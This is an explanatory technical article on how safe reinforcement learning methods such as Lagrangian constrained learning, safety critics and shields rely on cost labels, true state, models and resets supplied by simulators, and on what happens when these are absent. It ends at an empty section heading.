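# How reinforcement learning safety techniques depend on privileged simulator state

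## What a simulator knows and the agent does not

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over thousands or millions of rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that brought more reward. Researchers have used this method to play Go and Dota, control robots, and learn Atari games from raw screen pixels.

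Reinforcement learning agents do most of their trial and error in simulators, where crashes damage no hardware. Safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep agents from doing harm during and after training, also works largely in simulators. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who introduced a suite of simulated safety tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, expect training to move into the real world as situations become too complex to simulate. The field would then lose both harmless crashes and the simulator's data. A simulator stores the exact position and speed of everything in it, and many safety techniques use those values or something computed from them, but an agent with only a camera has no access to them.

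The standard mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the subject, defines it by five parts: a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, a reward function *R*, a transition function *P* that gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present action, and on nothing earlier. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

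return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

That definition does not refer to harm. If the quickest route to the goal runs through a vase and the reward depends only on speed, the best policy breaks the vase. Safety researchers therefore add a second number that scores harm (which gives a constrained Markov decision process), a component that can block an action, or a side-effect penalty, which lowers the reward when the agent makes changes the task did not require. Each addition needs information about the world that is readily available in a simulator.

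### State, observation and latent state

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used the physics simulator MuJoCo to build a U-shaped maze in which a ball rolls towards a goal, with a block somewhere in its way.

The *state* is the full description of the environment at one moment. Since the walls never move, six numbers are enough here: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and two for the block's position. The simulator stores and updates them at every step. Anyone with these six numbers and a map of the maze could work out whether the next push ends in a collision.

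An *observation* is the data an agent receives from its sensors. In the maze, each observation contains two consecutive camera frames of 64 by 64 pixels, plus the ball's own position and velocity, which stand in for readings from a robot's motion sensors. A colour frame holds 12,288 numbers, but none of them directly gives the block's position. The block appears only as a patch of pixels, and the agent has to learn that the patch matters. When observations leave out part of the state, the problem is *partially observable*. An ideal agent then keeps a *belief*, which *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability for every possible state given all the observations and actions so far.

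The usual notation makes it easy to miss the gap between state and observation. OpenAI warns its readers that formulas often use the symbol *s*, for state, where the agent has only an observation. A paper may therefore write the policy as π(a|s) and the harm as c(s,a), with *s* standing for an image in the first and a row of coordinates in the second.

Images are large, so most modern agents that work from them compress them first. A network called an *encoder* maps observations to a shorter vector, the *latent state*, and the agent acts on that vector. The main encoder in the maze outputs 192 numbers. An encoder and a learned predictor of the next latent state, given an action, together form a *world model*, which the agent can use to try out a plan before it moves.

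Nobody decides what each of the 192 numbers in the learned latent state stands for. In classical robotics, by contrast, a designer picks the state variables, as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) points out. An engineer who cannot measure where the block is still has a variable for its position and can attach an uncertainty to that variable. A learned latent state may contain nothing that corresponds to the block, which leaves no variable to attach an uncertainty to. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes the same loss of information, noting that distinct physical states can collapse to a single latent value.

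### Five kinds of help

*Privileged state* is information that the simulator gives a safety technique and that an agent outside the simulator would not have. It comes in five forms: a cost or unsafe label, a readout of the true state, a model for looking ahead, a finite list of states, and resets that allow the same moment to be replayed.

The most familiar example is the *cost signal*, a number at each step that measures the harm done, separate from the reward. A *labelling function* is a rule that marks each state safe or unsafe, and the unsafe states form the *failure set*. In the maze, touching a wall or the block is unsafe, and the physics engine already tracks contacts. The rules in Ji and colleagues' suite are about as simple. In one family of tasks the cost is 1 whenever the robot's speed, √(vₓ² + v_y²), exceeds a limit, and in another it is 1 whenever the robot's *x* coordinate strays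 too far from zero. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, still builds its costs from collisions, speed, height, contact between a restricted limb and the ground, and boundary crossings, all of which are available from a physics engine. Outside safety research, environments seldom give the agent these quantities as a separate signal. *Safe CoR* (2024) notes that Safety Gym, OpenAI's earlier suite, differs from typical environments in providing a cost function.

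A readout of the true state goes further and gives the technique the coordinates themselves. Mootz and colleagues' *safety filter* accepts or overrides actions at run time, and they include a reference version that takes the block's position directly from the simulator. The readout that Huang and colleagues list for a simulated quadrotor consists of the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, the craft's velocity, acceleration, rotation and orientation, and its last three actions. A real drone could measure several of these with cheap sensors, but not the exact position of every hazard.

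Looking ahead means running the physics forward to find out what an action would do. A *shield*, for instance, checks a proposed action against a model and a labelling function, and replaces the action if it may lead to an unsafe state. The technique does not have to contain the equations of motion. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) queries MuJoCo as a black box. The labels in the maze also require looking ahead. Each action there is a burst of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches anything during the pushes or the braking that follows, so the simulator has to run both before the action can be labelled.

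Some techniques also store a value for every state, so they need the states to be few enough to list (an *enumerable state space*). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one well-known test suite, AI Safety Gridworlds, as 10-by-10 grids in which the agent moves left, right, up or down. The maze has seven free cells. If the ball could only sit in a cell and speed did not matter, the block could be in any of the seven and the ball in any of the other six, so a table of every state would have 42 rows. A table of every possible 64-by-64 colour image, at the usual 256 levels per colour, would have a number of rows almost 30,000 digits long.

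A simulator can reset to exactly the same moment and change one thing. Mootz and colleagues simulate the same ball position, velocity and action with the block in two different cells, and keep the cases where the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. With a physical robot, someone would have to put everything back by hand and get the ball moving at the same velocity.

A simulator offers all five at once, but a method can give up one and keep the others. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) gives up the per-step cost. An evaluator labels whole stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the method infers from those labels which steps were unsafe. This is harder than reading the cost directly, because one unsafe step makes the whole stretch unsafe, so a harmless step can be labelled unsafe in one stretch and safe in another. The inferred cost is still a function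 of state and action, so the method keeps that information. In the artint.info textbook section *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts with the complete list of states but not the transition probabilities or the reward function. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) takes the coordinates away from the agent but still uses Safety Gym's cost to measure how safe it is.

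A method can use any of the five kinds of help without the others, but one kind can often be derived from another. Combining the true state with a rule defining harm gives a cost, and resets combined with the simulator's physics can generate as many labels as needed. So a method that doesn't take one kind of help as input at run time may still depend on it through its training data.

### What the agent reads and what the safety technique reads

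Papers often conflate whether the agent has access to the true state with whether the safety technique does. A phrase such as "safe learning from pixels" describes only the agent's access.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), the agent works from camera images in Safety Gym. In one task it pushes a box that blocks its view, so it has to rely on its latent state. The simulator computes the cost from coordinates the agent doesn't have, and registers an entry into a hazard zone whether or not the agent could have noticed it. Training uses that cost to hold the agent to a limit.

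Huang and colleagues designed their method so that the policy acts only on camera input. During training, the critics, which are networks that estimate future reward and future cost, also receive the simulator's state, as do the parts that predict the cost of each step. None of these parts is used after deployment. Across three tasks from a benchmark called Guard, the average reward was 10.68, against 4.52 for a comparable method without the privileged information, while the average cost barely differed (4.59 against 4.24). The extra information therefore improved performance but not safety on those tasks. The safety results were better on Safety-Gymnasium, where costs were close to zero once training settled.

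The same asymmetry can occur outside a simulator, when a physical robot's safety training depends on a sensor the agent does not have. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and labelled each moment unsafe when a thermal camera measured the wax at above about 72°C. One of their filters then had to work from an ordinary colour camera.

It helps to consider separately what a technique used in training and what it uses at run time. For example, the maze filters that read only a latent state need no coordinates at run time, but their training labels came from simulated contacts.

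### Four verdicts

Without privileged state, a safety technique may be unaffected, weakened, misdirected or undefined. The later sections place each technique in one of these categories. The category can change with the kind of privileged information removed. For example, losing its model causes a different problem for a shield than losing its labels.

A technique is *unaffected* if it never used the privileged state. For example, each push on the ball in the maze is capped between −1 and 1 along each axis, and the cap works the same way whether the agent acts on coordinates, pixels or 192 unlabelled numbers. An unaffected technique can still offer very little protection. This cap, for instance, does not stop the ball from rolling gently into the block.

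A *weakened* technique is still designed to prevent harm, but it loses its guarantee or refuses many safe actions. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a touch sensor stands in for the privileged source. A robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty, and a spill counts as a failure. A filter using only colour images cannot tell whether the bottle is full until rice comes out. The researchers compared it with a filter that also had the touch sensor, setting each filter's threshold so that it should let through only about 12% of spills. The colour-only filter was about as safe but much less useful. With a full bottle, both filters allowed the pour in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed it 60% of the time and the colour-only filter 18%.

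A *misdirected* technique still produces numbers, but they measure something other than harm. Suppose a designer wants a side-effect penalty that stops the ball from shoving the block around and, without coordinates, computes it as the change in the latent state. If a shift in the lighting changes the latent state's 192 numbers more than a displaced block does, the agent learns to avoid shadows and keeps shoving the block. This verdict is the hardest of the four to spot from a training curve, because the penalty is still computed at every step and no error appears.

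An *undefined* technique cannot be computed at all. The 42-row table is the clearest example. The method behind it stores a danger estimate for each state and updates that estimate on every visit. This fails with camera images, because in practice the method will never get exactly the same image twice. A designer can make it run by grouping similar images and treating each group as one state, but its safety then depends on the grouping. If a group mixes scenes where the block is in the ball's path with scenes where the path is clear, the method gives both the same danger estimate.

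## Constrained learning and the simulator's cost signal

Most work on safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a budget of harm and relies on the simulator to keep count. The formal version, a *constrained Markov decision process*, adds two items to the ordinary kind: a cost function c(s, a) and a budget *d*. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

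where J_R is the expected sum of rewards over an episode and J_C is the expected sum of costs.

The standard cost budget in Safety Gym is 25 per episode. An unsafe step there usually has a cost of 1, so a policy that spends 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard zone counts as safe. The constraint applies to the average over episodes, so a policy that runs nine episodes with no cost and then one with a cost of 250 also satisfies it. Papers differ on whether they discount later costs by a factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a collision 200 steps ahead counts for about 0.13 of a collision now. *CRAX* defines its constraint with discounting but reports undiscounted totals, which are easier to interpret.

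A designer could skip the budget and subtract the cost from the reward, but would then have to guess how much reward to subtract for each unit of harm. One of the methods tested in *CRAX* does this with a fixed weight of 1. In a task where the agent travels between goals, its cost was 10.2, well below the budget of 25, and it earned less reward than it could have. In a task where the agent pushes a block, the same weight led to a cost of 150.8.

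### The Lagrangian method

The usual remedy is to let training find the weight. The Lagrangian method combines the reward and the constraint in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is never negative and acts as a price on harm. Training pushes L up by changing the policy and down by changing λ. If a policy overspends its budget, a larger λ lowers L without limit, so an overspending policy cannot be the solution. If the policy underspends, L is lowest at λ = 0, and the price drops away. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step of size η gives the update

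λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

One round of training, or epoch, then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the simulator returns a reward and a cost at each step.
2. The program adds up the costs in each episode and averages the totals to estimate J_C.
3. It trains one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future cost.
4. It shifts the policy towards actions with a higher value of predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost.
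5. It updates λ.

Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the step size η is 0.01 and the multiplier λ is currently 0.5. If the epoch's cost is 40, λ rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15, to 0.65. Now consider a shortcut through a hazard zone that earns 3 extra points of reward and incurs 5 points of cost. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut has a net gain of 0.5. With λ at 0.65, it has a net loss of 0.25, so the next policy update discourages it. If the epoch's cost had been 10, λ would have fallen by 0.15, and shortcuts would have been penalized less.

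The method therefore steers the measured cost towards the budget. *CRAX* includes a Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy) and varies its settings one at a time on the goal and pushing tasks. The final cost stayed between 23.3 and 25.2. The method controlled the measured cost tightly, but its updates do not depend on whether that cost measures harm.

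### When the cost channel is silent

Suppose the agent keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, and the program records a zero wherever the simulator used to supply a cost. The measured J_C is then 0, so λ changes by 0.01 × (0 − 25) = −0.25 per epoch. It falls from 0.65 to 0.40, then 0.15, then 0, where it stays. From then on the agent maximises reward with no constraint.

Missing harm labels produce the same readings as an agent that never does harm, so the method removes the penalty on harm. If the cost signal is zero from the first epoch, the penalty weight λ stays at its starting value, which is zero for the Lagrangian PPO in *CRAX*.

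Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, gives an idea of how much harm would follow. On the easiest goal task, it earned a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4, while the Lagrangian version earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. The PPO agent cut straight through hazards to save a little time. When a simulated humanoid had to run below a speed limit, PPO's cost was 1,153 and the Lagrangian version's was 12. These PPO agents were trained without a constraint from the start. An agent that had first learned caution might take a while to reach costs that high, but once λ reaches zero, its objective is the same as theirs.

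Other constrained methods have the same weakness. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) has no learned penalty weight and instead enforces the constraint within each policy update. It still needs an estimate of J_C, and if that estimate is zero, the constraint does not limit its pursuit of reward. Even with a working cost signal, CPO meets the limit only approximately. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, it averaged a cost of 28.3 over four tasks with a limit of 25. Another method, CRPO, takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within budget and a step to reduce cost when it is not. If the simulator reported no costs, CRPO would only take steps to improve reward. A third, Sauté, adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations, and without reported costs that budget would never run down.

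A cost signal that always reads zero is easy to check for, although the check would sometimes flag safe agents too. A signal that misses only some collisions is harder to notice. If a detector misses half of all collisions at random, the learning algorithm holds the recorded cost at its limit of 25 while the real cost settles near 50. If the detector always misses one kind of collision, that kind adds nothing to the recorded cost, and the agent has an incentive to prefer it to the kinds that are detected.

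### Where the simulator gets the number

The cost is usually a line or two of geometry. CRAX inherits its navigation and velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and adds several others. Most of its costs take one of the forms below, multiplied by a weight. The right-hand column lists the information a robot would need to compute the same number outside the simulator.

| Task | Cost at each step | What a robot would need |
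|---|---|---|
| Reach goals or push a block, solid hazards | A fixed amount for each hazard touched | A touch sensor, and a way to tell hazards from other objects |
| Reach goals or push a block, round hazard zones | max(0, 1 − distance/radius), summed over zones | The centre and radius of every zone |
| Run below a speed limit | A fixed amount while speed exceeds the limit | Its own speed |
| Run under a low ceiling | An amount that grows with height above the limit | Its own height |
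| Walk with some feet raised | A fixed amount for each restricted foot on the floor | Contact sensors in its feet |
| Reach a target with an arm | A fixed amount for each hazard the arm overlaps | The position of the arm and of every hazard |

For example, an agent 0.1 metres from the centre of a round zone with a 0.4-metre radius would incur a cost of 0.75 times the weight.

The costs for speed, height and foot contact depend on the robot's own body, so a real robot could measure them fairly well. The other costs require a list of hazards. A zone exists only as a centre and a radius in the simulator's memory, and the agent can pass through it without touching anything. Better sensors could not detect it, and an agent that had never received the cost would have no physical reason to treat the zone differently from the rest of the floor.

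The benchmark withholds these coordinates from the agent. According to *CRAX*, agents in the navigation tasks detect goals and hazards with simulated lidar and compass sensors "rather than through privileged positions". The cost function still uses the positions, but it covers only the events its designer chose to include. In the pushing task, the agent incurs a cost when it touches a hazard but not when the block passes through one, so staying within the cost budget does not teach a Lagrangian agent to push the block around hazards.

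### Safety critics

An episode's total arrives too late to guide a single action. A *safety critic* fills the gap by predicting the cost still to come, given the present state and a proposed action. After each step, training moves its prediction Q_C towards a target:

target = c + γ × Q_C(next state, next action).

The target is the cost just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Some safety critics instead predict the probability of failure, and they can use almost the same rule. If failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of failing.

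Either kind of critic learns from the simulator's labels, and it eventually loses what it learned if the cost signal c is stuck at 0. Each training target is then the critic's own prediction for the next step, slightly reduced by discounting, so the predictions decay towards zero as training continues. The agent loses its estimate of danger as well as the penalty for it.

Freezing the critic would prevent that, so one way to do without the simulator might be to train the critic while labels are available, then use its predictions in place of the missing cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* introduces Safe SLAC, which trains a safety critic on a latent state. The critic's predictions were too biased to set λ. Agents failed to learn safe policies, and the standard corrections did not help, so Safe SLAC updates λ from the real cost of each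 training episode. The paper attributes the bias to how little the agent could see, learning from old data, and the one-step targets. A better predictor might work, but in these experiments the learned estimate could not replace the simulator's count even while the simulator was supplying fresh labels to train it.

### Acting from pixels with the cost still supplied

The Safe SLAC agent sees only camera images, but its training uses the simulator's cost in three places: the world model learns to predict the cost, the safety critic learns to predict its discounted sum, and the total cost of each episode sets the Lagrange multiplier λ.

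With all three in place, Safe SLAC converged to safe policies in all but one of six Safety Gym tasks. In the exception, a four-legged robot's cost slightly exceeded the budget of 25. Tripling the step size for λ made the robot considerably safer but lowered its reward. In the task where a box blocks the agent's view, the agent stayed safe but made little progress, while methods that read the simulator's sensor values earned much more reward. The researchers also tried replacing the latent state with a short history of observations and actions as the policy's input. On the task they used for the comparison, both versions ended up safe, and the latent state earned more reward. An agent can therefore stay within a budget while acting from a latent state, provided that something outside the agent still counts the costs.

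SafeDreamer also relies on the simulator's cost signal. Huang and colleagues describe it as combining Lagrangian methods with DreamerV3, an agent that learns by imagining sequences in a world model. In their experiments, it acted from 64-by-64 images and learned from the cost, with no other access to the simulator's state. It was the method without privileged information in their Guard comparison.

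PIGDreamer, Huang and colleagues' own method, adds critics and a cost predictor that take the simulator's true state as input during training. It trains two world models, one on camera images and one on the simulator's state, and runs them side by side for 15 imagined steps. Huang and colleagues give the cost predictor the true state because they consider accurate prediction from partial observations infeasible. If they are right, a cost predictor trained on images would struggle to replace the simulator's cost signal, no matter how many labels it had.

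The paper supports the design with a theorem that an agent's optimal value is at least as high when computed with access to the true state as when computed from its belief. It concludes that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. This conclusion is less well supported than the theorem, because the proof chooses the best action separately for every possible state, which an agent that cannot tell the states apart cannot do. The argument also extends the result from reward to cost by treating the two as equivalent, although a policy does not choose actions to maximise its cost.

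In the experiments, giving the critics the true state without aligning the image-based latent state with a better-informed one barely improved performance over the version with no privileged information. Most of the gain came from using the simulator to shape the encoder. Training a policy to copy a teacher with access to the true state did harm. The student, which could not observe what the teacher was reacting to, averaged a cost of 11.87 on Guard, against 4.24 for SafeDreamer.

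PIGDreamer's safety results are less certain than the paper's description of near-zero cost suggests. One table reports costs between 0.93 and 2.01 on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but another reports an average of 6.0 on the same tasks, with a limit of 2.

### The CRAX pixel results

*CRAX* is the largest recent test of constrained learning from images. It trained ordinary PPO and three constrained methods on three kinds of observation: a vector of sensor readings, images from a camera mounted on the agent, and images from a camera outside it. Only the observations changed between these versions, and the simulator computed the cost in the same way throughout.

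On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images. On the other three, every method earned less reward from the onboard camera than from the sensor readings, and even less from the outside camera. Images also made it harder to stay within the cost limit, especially with the outside camera. No agent learned to push the block from that view. The constrained methods earned less reward without being reliably safer.

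Ordinary PPO, which has no constraint to satisfy, also failed on the five tasks, so the agents were failing to learn the tasks rather than to satisfy the constraint. Each observation was also a single frame, which does not show how fast anything is moving, and this is a serious handicap in a task with a speed limit. *CRAX* did not test any methods that learn a world model, such as Safe SLAC and PIGDreamer. The evidence against constrained learning from pixels therefore comes mainly from the three tasks that the agents could learn, and it applies to fairly simple agents.

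*CRAX* also recorded how much harm the agents did during training. In the block-pushing task and another navigation task, every constrained method it examined noticeably exceeded the budget in this period, since an agent has to discover which behaviour is harmful before it can avoid it. The simulator labels these violations and also keeps them from doing real damage.

### What the theory of safe exploration assumes about cost

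Researchers on safe exploration try to prevent violations during training by keeping the agent within its cost budget in every episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a method called SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy, perhaps from a simulator, that is already safe. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, if the budget is 25, the cost incurred is 18 and the pessimistic estimate is 8 after discounting, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over.

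The guarantee holds with high probability under several assumptions, two of which concern the cost. The cost must lie between zero and a known maximum, and it must be *Lipschitz continuous* with a known constant, meaning that a small change in state or action can change the cost by only a proportionally small amount. The second assumption excludes the most common costs in the benchmarks, which jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. Such a cost changes by a full unit over an arbitrarily small distance, so it has no Lipschitz constant. SOOPER still stayed within budget on the Safety Gym tasks that Wendl and colleagues tried, so the method may depend on this assumption less than the proof does.

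Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a set of possible versions of the environment's dynamics and require the policy to meet the constraint in all of them. They assume that the cost is bounded and that at least one policy stays below budget, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that the agent's prior knowledge allows. They note that nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge of this sort.

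In both theories, the uncertainty is about what the world will do next. The agent may not know the cost function, and Wendl and colleagues learn it from data in their practical version, but both theories assume that the observed costs are correct. The methods must also evaluate the cost of imagined states that the agent has never visited, which requires a known formula or a learned one that generalises.

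If every cost were zero, SOOPER would behave a little differently from the thermostat. Its pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, so the agent would at first still hand over to the cautious policy in unfamiliar situations. As it collected data, the uncertainty would shrink and the handovers would stop, even in hazardous situations, because the agent would never have learned that they were hazardous.

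Learning from a latent state is less of a problem for the method. Wendl and colleagues ran it on embeddings from an image encoder in a task where a cart must swing up a pole while staying within a permitted range, and it kept to its budget. They also trained a physical race car to drive around three tyres, roughly doubling the starting policy's reward without violating the constraint. A motion-capture system supplied the car's measurements, which a simulator would provide in a simulated task.

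### Verdicts

Constrained learning is weaker when the agent acts on a latent state, even if it still receives the cost. The update for λ doesn't use the agent's observations, so it is unaffected. The policy and the safety critic do use them, so they are limited by the quality of the latent state. If two scenes have the same latent state, but the same action has a cost of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, the critic learns a value in between. Formal guarantees are also weaker, because they assume that cost is a function of the state, and here one latent state has two costs. Safe SLAC's results suggest that the practical effect can be small, while those in *CRAX* suggest that it can be large.

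Constrained learning is undefined without a cost signal, because J_C cannot be computed. If the software substitutes zeros for the missing costs, learning is misdirected, which is more dangerous because training continues and the safety figures look excellent. A designer could have people or a vision-language model supply the costs instead, but the method would depend on them just as much.

Neither conclusion applies to a policy that has finished learning. Safe SLAC's policy needs only images at run time, so without the cost signal it would still act as cautiously as it had learned to in the simulator. But it could not detect a new kind of harm, and nobody would have a running cost total to show that its learned caution no longer worked.

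## Shields and the labelling of unsafe states

A cost budget limits average harm, so it can't rule out any particular accident. A shield instead checks each action, using a model to predict the outcome and a labelling function to mark which outcomes count as harm. Early shields took both the model and the labelling function from a designer or a simulator. Some later shields learn their own model but still need an outside source for the labels.

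### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their method needs a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. It also needs an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. Before the agent first acts, an algorithm uses both to work out which actions to allow in every situation.

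Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The agent tries to learn how to save heating energy within those rules.

The algorithm turns the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves to an error state as soon as the system breaks a rule. The abstraction is another automaton, which describes how the water level can change. Combining them gives a game with 602 states. The environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the controller responds by opening or closing the valve. The controller wins if the game never reaches an error state.

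To solve the game, the algorithm starts with every state that is not an error. It discards any state where the environment has a move that leaves the controller no way to stay within the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to discard. From any remaining state, the controller can avoid errors forever. The shield allows only actions that lead to these states.

In the tank, the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out.

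If the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, a shielded agent never violates the specification, from the first step of training and with any learning algorithm. The shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, under the abstraction, the action could lead to a point where the agent can no longer avoid a violation.

The guarantee depends on the abstraction being right. If the pressure in the pipe rose and the valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. The game counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield isn't designed to handle one. The guarantee also covers only the rules in the specification, which don't include one about scalding water.

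At every step, the shield needs a label computed from the true state, such as the range that the water level falls in. A real tank could have a gauge for this. For the Atari game Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield's inputs from the state of the emulator, the program that imitates the original console. These inputs were the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The agent learned from screen images and never received these values. The shield used them to prevent all violations of two rules about surfacing, and it did not change the agent's performance.

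### Looking ahead in the emulator

Writing an abstraction of an Atari game is difficult because the game's dynamics are hidden inside the emulator. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses the emulator itself as the model. Its *bounded prescience shield* runs the game forward from the current state for a fixed number of steps, H, and chooses the agent's most preferred action that can begin a safe path of that length. If no such path exists, the shield allows the agent's original choice.

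Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there can be 5,832 sequences of three actions and almost 1.9 million of five. The shield usually avoids searching through these sequences by trying the agent's own plan first and rewinding only if the plan ends in a violation.

To measure safety, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 properties for about 30 games (the paper gives both 30 and 31). Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. They checked seven sets of trained agents, covering five well-known algorithms, and started each game from 30 slightly different moments. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

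Every set of agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties were satisfied by all of them. All the agents let the gun overheat, although they could have prevented it by not firing. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%.

Looking three steps ahead fixed all the violations that Giacobbe and colleagues had classed as simple, where the mistake comes at most 10 frames before the harm. Many other properties did not improve. With a five-step shield, DQN, the oldest of the five algorithms, still had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties. In Bowling, one property forbids missing all the pins, but the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. By the time the miss is within the shield's range, no action can prevent it. Extending the range that far is impractical because the computation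 grows exponentially with the number of steps. A classical shield avoids this problem by solving the game in advance over an unlimited future.

Giacobbe and colleagues labelled unsafe states using rules based on the number of lives, the score and the screen, because the emulator's full state is mostly 128 bytes of memory that they found too hard to interpret. They warn that the image rules, such as checking the colour of certain pixels to detect overheating, took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

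### Latent shielding

Nobody can rewind the physical world to try another action. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the emulator with a world model that the agent learns from experience. They used Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3, and added a network that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. Their shield then checks each proposed action as follows:

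1. It starts from the current latent state and the proposed action.
2. It uses the world model to imagine N trajectories of H steps each. The later actions come from the agent's own policy, with some random noise.
3. It labels every imagined latent state and counts a trajectory as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.
4. If the unsafe share of the trajectories exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until it finds one with a safe trajectory. If there is none, it picks an action at random.

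In a grid world where the agent had to reach targets and avoid red squares, the shield imagined 20 trajectories of two steps. The threshold for intervening fell from 0.5 to 0.125 over training, so at first the shield intervened only if at least 11 trajectories were unsafe, but by the end 3 were enough.

The world model and the labelling network both start out untrained. If the shield is active from the beginning and the network initially labels everything unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, and the agent never collects the examples that would correct the network. He and colleagues therefore kept the shield off for the first 10 episodes, phased it in over the next 20, and used it all the time after that. In the first 100 episodes on a fixed grid, agents trained this way earned more reward than agents shielded from the start. However, this schedule leaves the agent unprotected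 when it is least competent.

He and colleagues compared their shield with an unshielded agent and with a bounded prescience shield that used the simulator:

| Grid | Shield | Test reward | Violations per test episode | Total training violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 13,148 | 2.25 | 2,306 |
| Fixed | Latent | 15,067 | 0.30 | 1,262 |
| Fixed | Simulator | 12,468 | 0 | 0 |
| Newly generated | None | 6,825 | 33.7 | 15,309 |
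| Newly generated | Latent | 8,084 | 4.50 | 14,018 |
| Newly generated | Simulator | 1,938 | 0 | 0 |

The latent shield cut test violations to less than a seventh of the unshielded agent's and earned the most reward. It was less effective during training. On the newly generated grids, it reduced total violations by only about 8%. The agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like, unless someone trains the model beforehand.

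The simulator shield's perfect record also has a disadvantage. Agents trained behind it had less accurate world models, and He and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents never saw an unsafe state. A perfect shield in the simulator would leave no examples of harm for training a learned shield to replace it.

### Seeing past the horizon

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can let the agent enter a state from which it cannot avoid harm. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries the agent into acid. If the imagined trajectory ends while the agent is still on the belt, it contains no unsafe state, even though the agent can no longer escape.

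Imagining longer trajectories is not an easy fix, because it makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the labelling network wrongly marks 1% of safe states as unsafe, and its errors are independent. A safe six-step trajectory then has about a 6% chance of a false alarm, and a safe 30-step trajectory has about a 26% chance. Errors in the predicted states also build up as trajectories get longer.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, *approximate model-based shielding*, instead adds a safety critic's estimate at the end of each trajectory. The critic can learn that standing on the belt leads to harm later. The method also trains a backup policy to keep predicted cost low, so the shield does not have to search for a safe action or choose one at random. With these changes, Goodall and Belardinelli did not need to phase the shield in. They report far fewer violations on a small set of Atari games,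 and faster learning in some cases, but call the results preliminary.

They also calculate how many trajectories the shield needs to imagine. To estimate the probability of a safe trajectory to within an error *e*, with at most a probability δ of missing by more, the number *m* must satisfy

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 trajectories. For the 20 trajectories in He and colleagues' grid world, the same formula bounds the error at about 0.3. The formula is conservative, so the typical error would be smaller. However, it assumes the trajectories come from the true environment. With a learned model, more samples only give a more precise estimate of what the model predicts, and the model may be wrong.

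### Recovery-based shielding

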